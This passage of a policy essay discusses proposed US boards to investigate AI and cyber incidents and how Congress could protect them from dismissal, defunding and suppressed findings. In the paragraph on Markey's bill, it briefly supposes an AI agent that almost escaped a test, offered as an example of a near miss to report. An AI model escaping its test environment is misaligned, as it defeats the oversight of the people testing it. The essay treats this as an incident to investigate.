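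The board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. It couldn't regulate anyone, and its findings wouldn't create civil or criminal liability. A majority of members would have to vote for each investigation.

Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill would set rules on membership, conflicts of interest and access to information, but doesn't describe how those rules would work. The two most important details are whether the developers' employees could be members and whether they would have to step aside when the board investigated a competitor as well as their own employer.

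The bill would also require the board to publish its criteria for choosing incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Published criteria could make it harder for the department to steer the board away from an embarrassing case. But the majority rule could also block an investigation if the president appointed members who didn't want one, or left seats empty.

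Senator Markey's rival bill, from September, would put its board outside CISA, give it subpoena power and require it to publish its findings. The board could examine failures of government oversight, which is easier if its members don't work inside one of the agencies involved. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board would also study near misses, using a voluntary and anonymous reporting system. An engineer could, for example, report an AI agent that almost escaped a test.

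Markey's board would probably also have the better claim to for-cause protection. In *Slaughter*, Roberts stressed that the 1935 case had covered only bodies with "no place in the executive department", and a board inside CISA plainly has such a place. The subpoena power could weaken Markey's claim, but he could reasonably accept that risk, since a board that can't get documents isn't much use even if its members are protected from dismissal.

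### What protects a board whose members can be fired

Congress can still make it costly for a president to interfere with a board.

Staggered terms are lawful because the Supreme Court accepts fixed terms as long as the president can end them early. But the firing of the National Science Board suggests that staggered terms alone give a board little protection. They work better if the Senate has to confirm each new member, because a president who fires the whole board then can't replace it alone.

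As with Trahan's assistant secretary, though, an empty post could suit a developer. Congress could deal with this by deciding in advance what happens when the board can't act. The law could keep the last danger threshold in force and still require developers to hand over new models and wait. The NSA review in Gottheimer's bill has the opposite default, because a missed deadline frees the developer to release its model.

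Easy dismissal can also let a president replace an underqualified official. In November, the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, with Kirsten Davies, who had run cybersecurity at large companies. Cairncross had carried out the June executive order on frontier models. Senators had questioned his lack of cyber experience but confirmed him. An unnamed person told The Wall Street Journal that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the right credentials. If that account is right, a strict for-cause rule might have kept a less qualified official in the job.

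#### Money

Fixed funding protects an agency from Congress more than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of through annual appropriations, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau didn't need any money for the next quarter. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could request by almost half.

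An AI board could have the same problem if its chair decided whether to collect the money. The law could instead transfer a fixed sum automatically every quarter and require the board to spend a minimum amount on testing. A hostile chair could still spend the money badly, but would find it harder to shut down the work.

#### Publication and reports to Congress

A duty to publish is probably the best of these protections, if it is specific. No statute required CAISI to publish its assessments of models, so there was no clear duty to enforce when the administration stopped it from publishing them in June.

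A case about the federal budget shows how a court can enforce a clearer law. Congress had required the White House budget office to post its decisions on releasing agencies' money online within two business days. The office took the website down in March 2025. Two watchdog groups sued, a judge ruled in July that the removal was illegal, and the site was back in August. The judge would have had much less to enforce under a law that told a board to "promote transparency."

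For an AI board, Congress could set a deadline for publishing each finding, a short list of details the board may withhold, and a requirement to send anything withheld to named congressional committees. Congress could also require the board to send its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, as the NTSB must. The relevant committees would then see the board's original request, even if the president's staff later cut it.

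Deadlines are harder to set for investigations. Inquiries into plane crashes and oil spills can take years (DFRLab, *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024), so a president could dismiss the members long before they had anything to publish. The Salt Typhoon inquiry ended without an interim report. Requiring one every few months would preserve some of the board's findings if its members were dismissed.

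#### Inspectors general

Each large department has an inspector general, who looks for waste and misconduct and reports to Congress. An inspector general at Commerce could check whether a political appointee had told testers to change a result. But the president can dismiss inspectors general too. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because he could have given the notice and fired them again.

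The GAO, which answers to Congress, is harder for a president to influence. Every year, it could compare the testers' original results with the board's published findings. But it can't order anyone to change a decision, and its reports often come out long after the events they cover.

Suppose a board finds that a new model is over the danger threshold, and the president dismisses every member the next day. If the law requires the board to publish its findings within two days and keeps the developer's obligations in force, the staff still have to release the finding and the developer still has to hand over the model. New members would need Senate confirmation before they could reverse the finding. These rules would not help if a call from the president had changed the members' minds before the vote.
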